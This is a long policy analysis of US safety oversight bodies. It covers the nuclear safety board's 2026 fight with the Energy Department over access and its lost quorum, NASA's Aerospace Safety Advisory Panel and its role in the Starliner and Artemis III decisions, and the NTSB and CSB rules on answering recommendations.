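The Department met its deadlines when it refused a recommendation but not when it accepted one. A refusal needs only a letter, while an acceptance may require several offices to agree on new work. On 2 August 2021 the Department told the Board that it needed more time for its final decision, although the 30-day deadline had passed a month earlier. The law allows no extension at that step, but the delay probably did no harm, since the Department ended up accepting the recommendation. Even with an extension, its plan was due by early April 2022, but Granholm didn't send it until 27 June.

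The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2022) lists 17 milestones, the last due in December 2025. By late June 2024 the Department had reported 11 as complete. Most of these were reviews, reports and documents authorising later work. Two required only that offices begin acting on the reviews' findings.

The other six included nearly everything that might change what contractors have to do. The Department was to issue the new order, revise two technical standards and propose another amendment to the rule. It also had to consider whether plants classified under older standards were in the right hazard category, and finish the analysis that would cover defence in depth. The plan scheduled two of the six for December 2024, the last full month of Granholm's term, and the other four for 2025, under her successor, Chris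 Wright.

The Board's January 2026 *Report to Congress* listed deliverables from the plan that the Department had not provided. When the Board (2026) wrote to Congress again on 10 July, the Department had still not provided them or said anything about them, and it was leaving many of the Board's other requests unanswered. Granholm's acceptance remained in force, but the Board could not make her successor act on it.

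Accepted recommendations sometimes lead to finished work. By January 2024 NNSA had completed all 69 actions in its plan for Recommendation 2019-1, on accident hazards at Pantex, according to the Department's report to Congress for fiscal year 2024. That plan covered one plant, while the plan for the safety rule depended on several offices agreeing on new requirements for the whole weapons complex. Much of the work on the safety rule was also due after the Secretary who had promised it left office.

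The Department rejected the recommendation about the tritium plants, but the plants had new safety controls operating by October 2024. The Department's online list still marks both recommendations as open.

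## How the nuclear safety board lost its quorum and much of its access

In 2026 the Department of Energy refused some of the Board's requests for information and left many others unanswered. The two agencies had fought over access in 2018, and Congress had settled that dispute in the Board's favour, but the Board had shrunk from four members in 2018 to one by 2026.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Department issued Order 140.1, which replaced its instructions for dealing with the Board. The order sharply limited the Board's access to the contractors who run the weapons plants, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The Department also claimed the right to decide which requests fell within the Board's authority, and to withhold drafts and other papers written before a decision.

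The Board called Department officials to a public hearing that August. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the Board's staff testified they had struggled since May to get information, some of it about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the laboratory's plutonium facility. The officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety and refused to suspend the order.

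Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, passed in December 2019. Patricia Lee, the Board's only member in 2026, described the amended law in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. According to Lee (2026), the Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary for its work. The Secretary can turn away an individual only if that person lacks the right security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. Congress also barred the Board from publishing deliberative information, meaning the internal discussion that precedes a decision. That rule would have little purpose if the Department could keep such information from the Board.

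The Department then issued a revised order, 140.1A, which acknowledged the Board's right to deliberative information. The two agencies still disagreed about what the new order meant, and in October 2020 GAO found that they had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles. Congress directed them to write an agreement, and in February 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding with rules on access and communication. They added a supplementary agreement a few months later. These documents covered routine matters, such as letting Board staff join safety meetings, see schedules and use site databases.

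### A divided board

Two weeks before the 2018 hearing, the Board's members were divided over a plan by the acting chairman, Bruce Hamilton, to cut the full-time staff from 100 to 79. Joyce Connery, the only member to vote against it, called it an overreach, according to Defense Daily's *DNFSB Member Connery Slams Reorg*.

Two outside reviews that year criticised how the Board ran itself. The Board commissioned one from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management. The other came from the inspector general who serves both the NRC and the Board. Both reviews traced the agency's problems mainly to divisive and dysfunctional relationships among Board members. The Board and its staff had lost confidence in each other. In 2017 the agency scored about 39 out of 100 for employee engagement and satisfaction.

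By 2024 the score had risen to 70. In 2025 GAO found that the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations that GAO and the two other reviewers had made. For example, the Board had appointed an executive director to run daily operations, and its members were discussing more matters together instead of voting separately in writing. It had partly addressed the other five, which included recommendations to plan its workforce and streamline its procedures. Almost 60 percent of its roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024.

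The 2018 criticism of the members' working relationships was serious, because a board that cannot agree will struggle to give timely advice. But all of those members have since left, and the Department did not cite poor management in its March 2026 instructions limiting the Board's access.

### From five members to one

A change meant to reduce infighting later worsened the Board's shortage of members. The 2019 law that strengthened its access also barred members from staying on after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. Board officials told GAO that Congress wanted turnover among members who did not work well with others.

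Nomination and confirmation took more than a year for each of the two members serving in mid-2025. A five-year term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee took her seat nearly two years into her term. She cannot serve a second term.

The Board last had all five members in 2017. It first lost its quorum of three in October 2023, when a member resigned, and regained it in July 2024. On 31 January 2025 Connery, by then the chair, retired, and the Board (2025) notified Congress that it had lost its quorum again. William Isaac White might have been the third member needed for a quorum. His nomination was before the Senate in September 2024, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *NRC CHAIR CONFIRMED BY SENATE*, but he had not joined the Board by the time Connery left.

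That left Lee and Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, whose term ended on 18 October 2025. He could have stayed only to preserve a quorum, and the Board no longer had one, as Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* pointed out. The 2019 limit therefore removed one of the last two members before anyone could replace him, though it did not cause the Board to lose its quorum that year.

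### What the Board cannot do without a quorum

The Board can still issue recommendations for a time after losing its quorum. It issued its January 2024 transport recommendation about three months into its first period without one, and Granholm still answered it.

GAO reports that under the law, the Board can essentially offer only non-binding advice after a year without a quorum. Its engineers can keep working, but it cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings. GAO's summary puts the loss of these powers earlier, when the Board fell to one member. On either reading, the Board has lacked them since the end of January 2026.

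The Board's recommendations were never binding, but the Secretary had to answer them. The law requires an answer only to formal recommendations, so the Department can ignore a letter from the Board's engineers with the same findings and proposed remedy, without publishing a refusal or explaining itself to Congress.

The Board tried to keep its other main tool, the binding reporting requirement. The day before he left, Summers told Wright in a letter from the Board (2025) that he would delegate the authority to issue these requirements while the Board lacked a quorum. Lee has since issued such requirements, but she cannot use them to make the Secretary accept or reject a remedy.

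The staff also kept working, and Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that they were still evaluating safety at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the Board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. But by April 2026, some of the Department's career officials were citing the missing quorum as a reason not to answer certain requests.

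Lee replied that the Secretary's obligation to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that the Board had properly delegated the powers it was using. Her argument is strongest on access, because the Board's staff need information even without a quorum. It may be weaker on new reporting requirements, which depend on whether Summers's delegation is still valid after a year without one.

### From slow answers to refusals

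On 6 January 2026, Lee (2026) told Congress that the Secretary had not formally denied the Board any information in the previous six months. But she complained of delays, one of which had already made the Board's advice late.

NNSA's leaders were considering exempting an underground laboratory in Nevada from requirements on automatic fire suppression and the safety of people underground. The laboratory is for subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Lee, NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months to discuss the fire strategy with NNSA, but NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption before the discussion took place.

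In January and February, NNSA began withdrawing access that the Board's staff had held for years. It excluded them from a regular safety call with its sites, and its Nevada office cut off their access to databases without telling them.

On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the Department's environmental management office, sent field managers a memorandum about the Board. They wrote that field offices had sometimes complained of Board staff seeking more access than the law allows. They told employees to keep cooperating with requests within the Board's authority. If employees thought a request might fall outside it, they were to provide nothing and refer the request to headquarters and the Department's lawyers. These instructions would override any conflicting orders until the Department updated those orders.

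DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) describes a meeting on 16 April between the Board's staff and the field office's general counsel about a "recent trend" of denials under the memorandum.

### The legal dispute

On 29 April Lee sent Wright her objections. Her main objection was that the memorandum's instructions depend on the Department judging whether a request is within the Board's jurisdiction. She wrote that the law requires access to what "the Board considers necessary" and gives the Secretary no power to overrule that judgement.

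The Department is right that the Board's authority has limits. It does not cover civilian nuclear facilities or weapons design, and a board with no outside check could keep widening its reach. But the Department is the organisation under review, so letting it set those limits allows it to shield its own decisions. It had claimed the same power in Order 140.1. Congress responded by narrowing the grounds for refusing the Board access, and GAO later found the claim inappropriate.

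McConnell and Sosson also told staff not to give the Board draft standards or deliberative information. They argued that the Board may review only standards already in force, and that the Department must protect the private deliberations of the President and the Secretary. Lee pointed out that Congress had added a rule barring the Board from publishing deliberative information, which implies that the Board will receive it. She added that the Department had accepted this in Order 140.1A and in the 2022 memorandum of understanding.

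Drafts matter a great deal in this dispute because the Department is rewriting its basic nuclear safety rules. It had stopped using its established system for circulating proposed changes to its own experts and the Board for comment. If the Board sees a rule only once it is in force, it can no longer help shape it, as happened with part of Recommendation 2020-1.

The last dispute was about weapons. The memorandum cites a provision that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. It omits the next sentence of the law, which entitles the Board to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its other work. Lee accepted that the Board does not oversee weapon design, but maintained that it does oversee the safety of assembling and dismantling weapons at plants such as Pantex.

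The wording of the law favours the Board on the points about drafts and weapons information. The Department might have had answers to Lee's arguments, but it did not give them to her. The Board's acting general counsel had raised the objections with the Department's lawyers on 18 March and asked for a meeting. By 29 April the lawyers had neither replied nor arranged a meeting.

Lee therefore imposed a reporting requirement, asking Wright to explain within 30 days how the Department would provide the overdue material or to state formally that he was denying the requests. A formal denial would have recorded the decision as the Secretary's. Wright had not answered by the 30 May deadline, or by 10 July, when Lee reported to Congress.

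### What the Department withheld

In its July report, the Board called the problems with access the most significant in its history. It listed eight requests, all involving NNSA, that the Department explicitly denied between January and June 2026. The table gives the reasons NNSA offered.

| What NNSA denied or restricted | Its stated reason |
|---|---|
| Regular safety and operations call with its sites | Only for NNSA staff and contractors |
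| Managers' reports and startup notices from Nevada | Some content did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| Schedule of safety-analysis work in Nevada | Some content did not concern defence nuclear facilities |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee | Deliberative or pre-decisional |
| Planning meetings on infrastructure | Pre-decisional, and largely about facilities outside the Board's remit |
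| Technical reviews behind safety exemptions at Pantex | For internal use only |
| Council meetings on subcritical experiments | An "internal review" had decided against inviting the Board |
| Schedule of subcritical experiments | Content went beyond the Board's mission |

NNSA provided some of the information on this list. It sent the slides from its safety call, as well as the Nevada reports and a schedule with parts blacked out. The Board complained that the slides left out some of the discussion and that the deletions hid information it needed to judge conditions at facilities under its jurisdiction.

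Some of the losses were of routine access, such as a weekly report or a seat at a planning meeting. This access matters because the Board's staff use it to learn which documents to ask for and to raise problems before the Department has spent money on the wrong solution.

The Pantex reviews are more directly about safety. NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from central requirements of the nuclear safety rule for two parts of the plant. The Board wanted to see the technical case for the exemptions, and it couldn't judge whether they were sound without the reviews NNSA had used to approve them.

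The report also listed "constructive denials", meaning requests that the Department had left unanswered for so long that the Board treated them as refused. Eight responses to the Board itself were overdue, including the unfinished work on Recommendation 2020-1 and the annual report that followed the rejection of Recommendation 2019-2. Another nine requests came from the Board's staff, who had asked for draft changes to the rule that protects workers from radiation and for a memorandum on dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable.

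Answers to two of the nine requests would have come too late to help. One request concerned the fire review at the Nevada laboratory. In the other, the staff had asked by December 2025 for a list of regulations that the Department might allow to expire. The Department still had not sent the list when it issued a final rule in May 2026 adding expiry provisions to several of its regulations.

The most worrying item on the list may be a stalled review of electrical testers at Pantex. Workers there use the testers when they assemble, take apart and refurbish nuclear explosives. Stray electrical energy from a tester could create a serious hazard, and the testers also check that certain safety components work. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents about the testers. NNSA took part in meetings in January and February, then suspended its cooperation on 11 March, the day after the memorandum. It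 said it was considering whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. Four months later it had not announced a conclusion.

The Board could not finish the work needed to determine whether the testers are safe, and nothing in the July report shows that they are unsafe.

The Department maintained some contact with the Board. It sent one overdue report that Lee had mentioned in January, about preventing an explosion of radioactive waste at Hanford, and it answered three reporting requirements in the first half of 2026. In April Lee described some recent meetings as productive. Neither her April letter nor the July report mentions the Board's power to issue subpoenas.

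### The position in December 2026

The trade publication Exchange Monitor covered the July report within a week in its *Morning Briefing* (2026). In September a bipartisan committee of the New Mexico legislature unanimously approved letters to Wright and President Trump. The members warned of an "urgent threat" from weaker safety requirements and the obstruction of independent oversight, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). The committee could draw attention to the dispute but has no authority over the federal Department.

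Congress has the authority to act and had received both of Lee's reports. The annual defence bill that advanced in the House in July would let the Board spend up to $45 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. That would pay for engineers and inspectors, but the Board would still be unable to make recommendations while its seats are empty.

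Access and membership were still unresolved in November. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), which introduces a 12 November briefing with Connery among the speakers, said that the Department was still denying the Board's requests and that the White House had not nominated the required number of members. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons policy and sides with the Board, but news coverage also suggests that the access problem continued. On 23 November, Neugeboren reported in The Nevada Independent that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

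The Board needs at least two more members for a quorum. If confirmation takes as long as it did for Lee and Summers, people nominated in December 2026 would not take their seats until about the start of 2028. Lee's term ends in about 2027, and under the 2019 limit she cannot stay longer unless the Board has a quorum that it would lose without her.

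## NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

NASA's Administrator appoints the members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises the agency. The panel therefore does not have to wait for the White House and the Senate to fill its seats, but this also means that NASA chooses its own reviewers.

Congress created the panel in 1968, the year after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts. The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, allows up to nine members with six-year terms, and no more than four may be NASA employees. The panel advises the Administrator and Congress on hazards, safety standards, and "management and culture related to safety".

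The panel is very small. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* puts its yearly cost at $700,000, including up to two NASA employees, while the House defence bill of July 2026 would let the nuclear board spend up to $45 million. The Administrator appoints one of these NASA employees as the panel's executive director, who calls and adjourns every meeting and approves the agenda. This arrangement is normal for federal advisory committees, but it leaves the panel with no staff of its own.

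With these resources the members rarely do detailed technical analysis. They visit NASA's centres and contractors, interview managers and astronauts, and watch how decisions are made. Unlike the nuclear board, they have no legal right of access. The law mentions only safety studies and plans "referred to" the panel, so what they see depends on NASA's goodwill. NASA has been generous in recent years, and in 2024 it let members sit in on Flight Readiness Reviews, the meetings where managers decide whether a spacecraft is fit to fly.

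The panel meets about four times a year and holds public sessions, such as a 90-minute one scheduled for 31 August 2026. Anyone who missed earlier sessions may struggle to find out what happened, because in August 2026 the latest minutes on NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* page were from February 2024.

### NASA answers by custom

Neither the statute nor the charter requires NASA to respond to the panel's recommendations. The only report the statute requires is the panel's annual report to the Administrator and Congress.

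NASA usually answers the panel's recommendations, in letters from the Administrator's office to the panel's chair. The panel's 2007 annual report devoted about 60 pages to recommendations and NASA's responses. NASA's online table *Recommendations* gives the dates of the letters from both sides for 2008 to 2022, and many entries link to several rounds of correspondence.

Without a deadline, NASA's response times vary widely. NASA answered four recommendations from the panel's July 2012 meeting in 81 days, but took almost 22 months to answer a July 2009 recommendation on robotics. The only answer in the table to a 2019 recommendation on spacesuits is dated September 2022.

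The panel's statute does not require NASA's Administrator to respond to its recommendations, whereas the Energy Secretary must answer the nuclear board's by legal deadlines. NASA also has no duty to write a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts, or to tell Congress when that work falls behind.

The law also does not require NASA to publish its answers, and NASA does so voluntarily but not reliably. The current page, NASA's *ASAP Recommendations*, stops at 2022, and in August 2026 it still listed as open a recommendation that the panel had closed in 2024. The older table lists one recommendation twice, once as open and once as closed.

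The panel's annual reports list its open recommendations, along with NASA's answers, and give a colour to each one that NASA has answered. Red means that the concern is long-standing or has no solution in sight, yellow means that the panel doubts NASA is handling it adequately, and green means that NASA is handling it well. The panel cannot make NASA reply, but the reports let it show Congress which recommendations NASA has not answered, because those have no colour.

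### The Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the shuttle's wing during launch.

The panel had warned about the shuttle but not about the foam. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. He did not expect trouble on the next few flights. NASA was postponing upgrades and maintenance to save money, and he feared nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin.

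In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the panel had had little influence on NASA. All nine members resigned in September.

A duty to respond might have forced NASA to explain in writing which upgrades it was postponing and why it thought that was safe, but it probably would not have saved Columbia. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights, and NASA's managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. The panel's general warning about money and ageing equipment gave them no particular reason to look at the foam again.

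NASA rebuilt the panel quickly, and the new members held a public meeting on 29 January 2004, four months after the resignations. The nuclear board has had no quorum since January 2025. When an agency appoints its own advisers, it can replace them more easily, but it can also more easily choose friendly people. The announcement of the new panel, carried by SpaceNews, included a promise of "extra steps" to ensure its independence. But it also set two-year terms for new members, extendable to six years, so members who wanted to stay needed NASA's approval. The current charter has returned to six-year terms.

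Under the 1968 law, the panel advised only the NASA Administrator. The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 also required it to report to Congress every year. The panel had written annual reports since 1971, but according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports*, it issued none for 2003 and switched to quarterly reports in 2004.

It also gave the panel the new job of assessing, in every annual report until the shuttle retired, whether NASA was complying with the accident board's recommendations (FindLaw, *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*). The accident board had finished its work and could not check this itself. In 2008 the panel was still pressing NASA about open recommendations from the Columbia investigation, and NASA wrote to the panel about them that December and again in March 2010.

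### What the panel counts as closed

The older online table lists 126 recommendations from 2008 to 2022, counting lettered parts separately. It shows 119 as closed (counting one that has two entries), five as open and two with no status. The panel issued 73 of the 126 in the first three years and 17 from 2015 onwards. The early ones covered matters as small as alcohol testing and fall protection, while recent ones tend to concern the whole agency.

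The panel decides when to close a recommendation, and it may close one long before NASA has finished the work. The table below lists the five recommendations open at the end of 2024 and the two the panel closed that year, as given in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| Recommendation | Year made | Answer | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the law and procedures for investigating crewed accidents | 2015 | NASA agreed in 2016 | Open |
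| Replace the space station's ageing spacesuits | 2019 | NASA hired a company, which withdrew in 2024 | Open |
| Name a lead agency for space traffic (addressed to Congress) | 2020 | Congress funded a Commerce Department office | Closed |
| Write a strategy for at least 20 years | 2021 | NASA agreed | Open, with "great strides" |
| Set up a "board of directors" of senior leaders | 2021 | NASA agreed with the aim but refused a new board | Open, with "great strides" |
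| Plan and fund a safe end for the space station | 2022 | NASA hired SpaceX to build a deorbit vehicle | Closed |
| Plan the move to commercial space stations in detail | 2023 | NASA agreed | Open |

In 2012 the panel first warned that debris could hit people on the ground if the space station fell out of orbit uncontrolled. It closed one recommendation on the subject because an agreement with Russia seemed close, then returned to the issue when technical problems emerged. In June 2024, twelve years after the first warning, NASA hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that would push the station safely into the atmosphere around 2030.

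The panel closed the recommendation that year, although the vehicle isn't due to launch until mid-2029. It also feared that NASA would take the money, more than $1 billion in total, from the budget for running the station safely until then. NASA would have needed a way to dispose of the station even without the panel, but the repeated warnings may have led it to award the contract sooner. The warnings also covered an emergency before 2030, and NASA now has a plan for one.

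Even when NASA agrees with the panel, a fix can stall if it depends on a contractor. The spacesuits on the station are about 40 years old, and the makers of several important parts, including the fabric, have gone out of business. As the panel wanted, NASA hired a company to develop new suits, but the company pulled out. The panel's 2025 report still listed the old suits among the station's most serious technical risks.

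### Boeing's Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams on its first crewed test flight. Five thrusters failed as it approached the space station. The crew flew the capsule by hand within 250 metres of the station while controllers recovered four of the five, and it then docked. After about two months of tests, NASA still couldn't say how likely the thrusters were to fail again. It sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

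The panel initially praised NASA. Its report for 2024 called the episode "A Case of Safety Culture" and concluded that NASA's commitment to safety was "unshaken". NASA had demanded proof that the capsule was safe, rather than leaving doubters to prove that it was dangerous. Another thruster failure during the empty capsule's return seemed to confirm the decision.

The same report did raise a concern about unclear authority. Boeing ran a meeting to assess the data, a NASA board then asked for more analysis, and the panel could not tell how the meeting and the board were related. The panel also could not tell who had waived a requirement for backup thrusters, apparently without the test data to justify the waiver. Before the flight, panel members had asked NASA's leaders whether such decisions might end up with the contractor, and the leaders had assured them that everyone understood their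 responsibilities.

By December 2025 the panel was much more critical. NASA had never declared the failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", either of which would have led its safety office to investigate. Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander, said this had contributed to an "excessive" period in which nobody was sure who owned the risk, according to Gizmodo's *Safety Panel Calls NASA Out for Downplaying the Boeing Starliner Mess*. The panel formally recommended that NASA rewrite its mishap rules to require a prompt declaration after any event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

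The panel's members watched the decisions closely in 2024, and the absence of a declaration was publicly known, but the panel took more than a year to object in public. Seeing NASA's experts argue carefully about how to bring the crew home may have made it easy for members to overlook what those experts had skipped at the beginning.

A 2015 recommendation might also have helped. The panel told NASA to work out its procedures for accidents on commercial spacecraft "well before any actual flights", including NASA's own role when a contractor investigates. Its main complaint then was about a different rule, which could require a presidential commission after the loss of an empty capsule. NASA agreed with the recommendation in 2016 and wrote again in 2017 and 2018, but the matter was still open when Starliner flew.

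On 19 February 2026 NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that NASA was classifying the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. NASA cited the capsule's loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the cost of the failures. According to KQ2, Isaacman called the earlier decision "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". His criticism is hard to reconcile with the panel's praise a year before.

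Isaacman had reasons to act besides the panel's criticism. NASA had set up its own investigation in February 2025, and the investigators finished in November, before the panel made its criticism public. They found hardware faults, gaps in testing, poor leadership and "cultural breakdowns". Isaacman had also taken office only in December and had no part in the original decision.

The panel's upcoming briefing to Congress probably affected when NASA announced the change, but there is no good evidence that it determined the classification. Isaacman called the press conference with less than two hours' notice and began by reading a letter to NASA's staff. As The Space Review noted, the letter mentioned that the panel was about to brief Congress on its annual report. NASA's leaders knew that Congress would soon hear about the missing declaration from someone else.

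The reclassification also corrected one case, but the panel had asked for a new rule. In NASA's public response to the annual report on 25 February, Isaacman said the agency had "owned our mistakes" and begun corrective actions, but he did not say it would rewrite the mishap rules.

### Artemis III

Artemis is NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Artemis II was to fly a crew around the Moon, and Artemis III would then land one near the south pole. The panel warned in its 2023 report that Artemis III involved too many things nobody had done before. A year later it called the mission "oversubscribed" and urged NASA to spread the new tasks over several flights, as NASA had done in Apollo.

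NASA kept the plan despite the panel's concern, so the panel formally recommended that NASA re-examine the goals and design of Artemis III and later missions. Members discussed the recommendation in public on 19 December 2025. The panel's annual report, published on 25 February 2026, concluded that Artemis III as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety", according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

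SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* lists many of the mission's firsts. The crew would use new spacesuits and a lander based on SpaceX's Starship, which had not yet reached Earth orbit. The lander would have to refuel in space, meet the crew's Orion capsule in lunar orbit, and touch down where nobody had landed before. The panel also questioned whether it was wise to land a vehicle six times as tall as it is wide on rough, badly lit ground. It thought the lander would probably not be ready within the next few years.

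Two days after the report came out, NASA changed the mission. Artemis III would now stay in low Earth orbit in 2027 and practise a rendezvous with one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin were developing. The crew might also test the new spacesuits. *Artemis Rewritten* (Chandra, 2026) reports that NASA moved the first landing to Artemis IV, with a target of 2028, and added an extra mission to make flights more frequent.

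This is close to what the panel had asked for, but NASA cannot have redesigned a Moon mission in two days. Isaacman suggested the timing was a coincidence, because NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. In his response to the annual report, he said the agency was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the report made this more urgent.

NASA also had a practical reason to change the mission. No lander would be ready to carry a crew in 2027, as The Space Review pointed out, so a flight that year could not have landed anyone regardless of the panel's advice. Isaacman compared the new plan with Apollo, which tested its lander in Earth orbit before trying to land on the Moon. The panel had made the same comparison in its 2024 report, but it would be obvious to anyone at NASA.

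The panel's advice had been public for two years before NASA acted on it, and the previous leadership had not changed the mission. The change of Administrator and the delays to the landers are therefore more likely causes of the decision than the panel. The panel's warnings may still have made it easier for Isaacman to drop the promised Moon landing from Artemis III. Doing so risked looking like a failure, and he could cite independent experts who had called the old plan unsafe.

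NASA did not accept everything the panel recommended. It kept the old plan's 2028 landing date in the new plan, although the panel had doubted that the Starship lander could be ready by then. The extra flight gives NASA a chance to find problems earlier, but SpaceX has no more time before the landing.

### Staff losses and NASA's control over safety

Both cases involve spacecraft that NASA buys as a service from companies instead of directing the design. In the third recommendation of its 2025 report, the panel asked NASA to write contracts that give it as much insight and control as its responsibility for the risk requires. NASA had used service contracts for vehicles that were still experimental, and the panel found that this had confused responsibilities and weakened the agency's technical oversight. With Starliner, the contract had discouraged NASA from asserting its responsibility for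 the crew.

NASA also needs people to use that control. The panel wrote that staff had left in 2025 "at a rate not seen in years", after budget cuts led to hiring freezes and incentives to retire. It expected the workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel linked these departures to pressure on "technical authority", NASA's system of engineers, safety officers and doctors who answer to separate managers and can challenge a project's decisions. In 2024 the panel credited these experts with an important part in the decision to bring Starliner home without its crew.

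The losses came as NASA was taking on more work. Contractors were responsible for integrating the parts of Apollo and the shuttle, but NASA is doing that job itself for Artemis. The panel also judged that budget cuts had pushed the space station to "the brink of safe operations" by reducing its supply flights, spare parts and staff. A broken component or late cargo ship that NASA could once have coped with might now force American astronauts to come home early.

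Isaacman responded more specifically to the staffing problem than to the mishap rules. He said NASA would convert some contractor jobs to civil-service posts to recover lost skills, and would reconsider when to build spacecraft, buy them or pay for a service. He had presented a workforce plan earlier in February, before the annual report appeared but two months after the panel's public meeting.

But NASA's Administrator cannot restore the station's budget alone, because Congress decides how much NASA can spend. Since 2020, the panel has addressed some of its advice directly to Congress. Brian Babin, who chaired the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, thanked the panel for its 2025 report and said that safety "must remain a high priority", according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*. Like NASA, Congress has no duty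 to answer the panel.

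## Accident investigators: the US transport and chemical safety boards

The nuclear board and NASA's panel each advise mainly one agency, but two other American boards advise anyone who could help prevent another accident, including regulators, manufacturers, trade associations and unions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents such as plane crashes, train derailments and pipeline explosions. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which Congress created in 1990 on the NTSB's model, investigates fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. Both can require companies to report accidents, but neither can set safety standards, fine a company for breaking them or close a plant.

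### Who has to answer

Section 1135 of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer every NTSB recommendation addressed to the Secretary. The Department of Transportation includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. Section 112(r)(6) of the Clean Air Act, reprinted in the CSB's *Legislative Authority*, requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor to answer CSB recommendations addressed to them. The Department of Labor includes the workplace-safety agency, OSHA.

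| | Transport board (NTSB) | Chemical board (CSB) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Secretary of Transportation | EPA Administrator and Secretary of Labor |
| Deadline | 90 days from receipt | 180 days from receipt |
| Choices | Adopt all, adopt part, or refuse | Start a rulemaking or issue orders, in full or in part, or decline |
| Reasons | For anything refused | For anything refused, and for departing from the board's schedule |
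| Timetable | For anything adopted | Only if the recommendation contains one |
| Publication | NTSB must post recommendations and replies online, free | No specific rule for replies, but CSB records are generally open |
| Yearly report to Congress | By the Secretary, on airline recommendations refused or unfinished | By the CSB, including what agencies have done |

Neither law sets a penalty for a late answer or requires an official who rejects a recommendation to decide on it again. Both deadlines are longer than the Energy Secretary's.

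Companies do not have to answer either board's recommendations. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks every recipient to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and its first tip is "Please respond." The CSB sends a letter asking for a plan, a timeframe and the name of a contact.

The CSB can order anyone who makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to submit written reports and answer questions by a date it chooses. Congress attached this power to the CSB's duties to investigate accidents and recommend safety measures, so the CSB might be able to order a company to report what it has done about a recommendation. But the CSB's rules for following up on recommendations mention only letters, phone calls, meetings and visits.

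### How the boards grade replies

Both boards give every recommendation a public status, which changes as the recipient replies and acts. The nuclear board's recommendations have no comparable status, so an outsider has to read the letters to learn whether the board is satisfied.

A new NTSB recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, it becomes "Open—Acceptable Response" if the recipient plans action that would comply, or "Open—Acceptable Alternate Response" if a different plan would meet the same aim. It becomes "Open—Unacceptable Response" if the recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB still hopes to persuade it.

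The NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable when the recipient has finished the work, and as unacceptable when the NTSB has no more evidence to offer and thinks further letters would be useless. If a recipient persuades the NTSB that the recommendation was wrong, for example because the proposed measure would create new problems, the status becomes "Closed—Reconsidered".

The CSB uses nearly the same categories but adds time limits, which are set out in *Board Order 022*, revised in June 2024. If a recipient hasn't replied after 90 days, staff send a reminder. After 270 days, they propose grading the recommendation as unacceptable. If it keeps that grade for three years, they review whether to close it. Recipients should normally finish within three to five years, but the order allows regulators and legislatures longer. When the CSB gives up on a recipient, it may issue a public statement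 about the failure.

Recipients can discuss a draft recommendation with the CSB's staff, much as the Energy Department sees the nuclear board's drafts, but the CSB expects them to keep the draft confidential. The staff also warn a recipient before proposing to grade its response "unacceptable", which gives it a last chance to send a better one.

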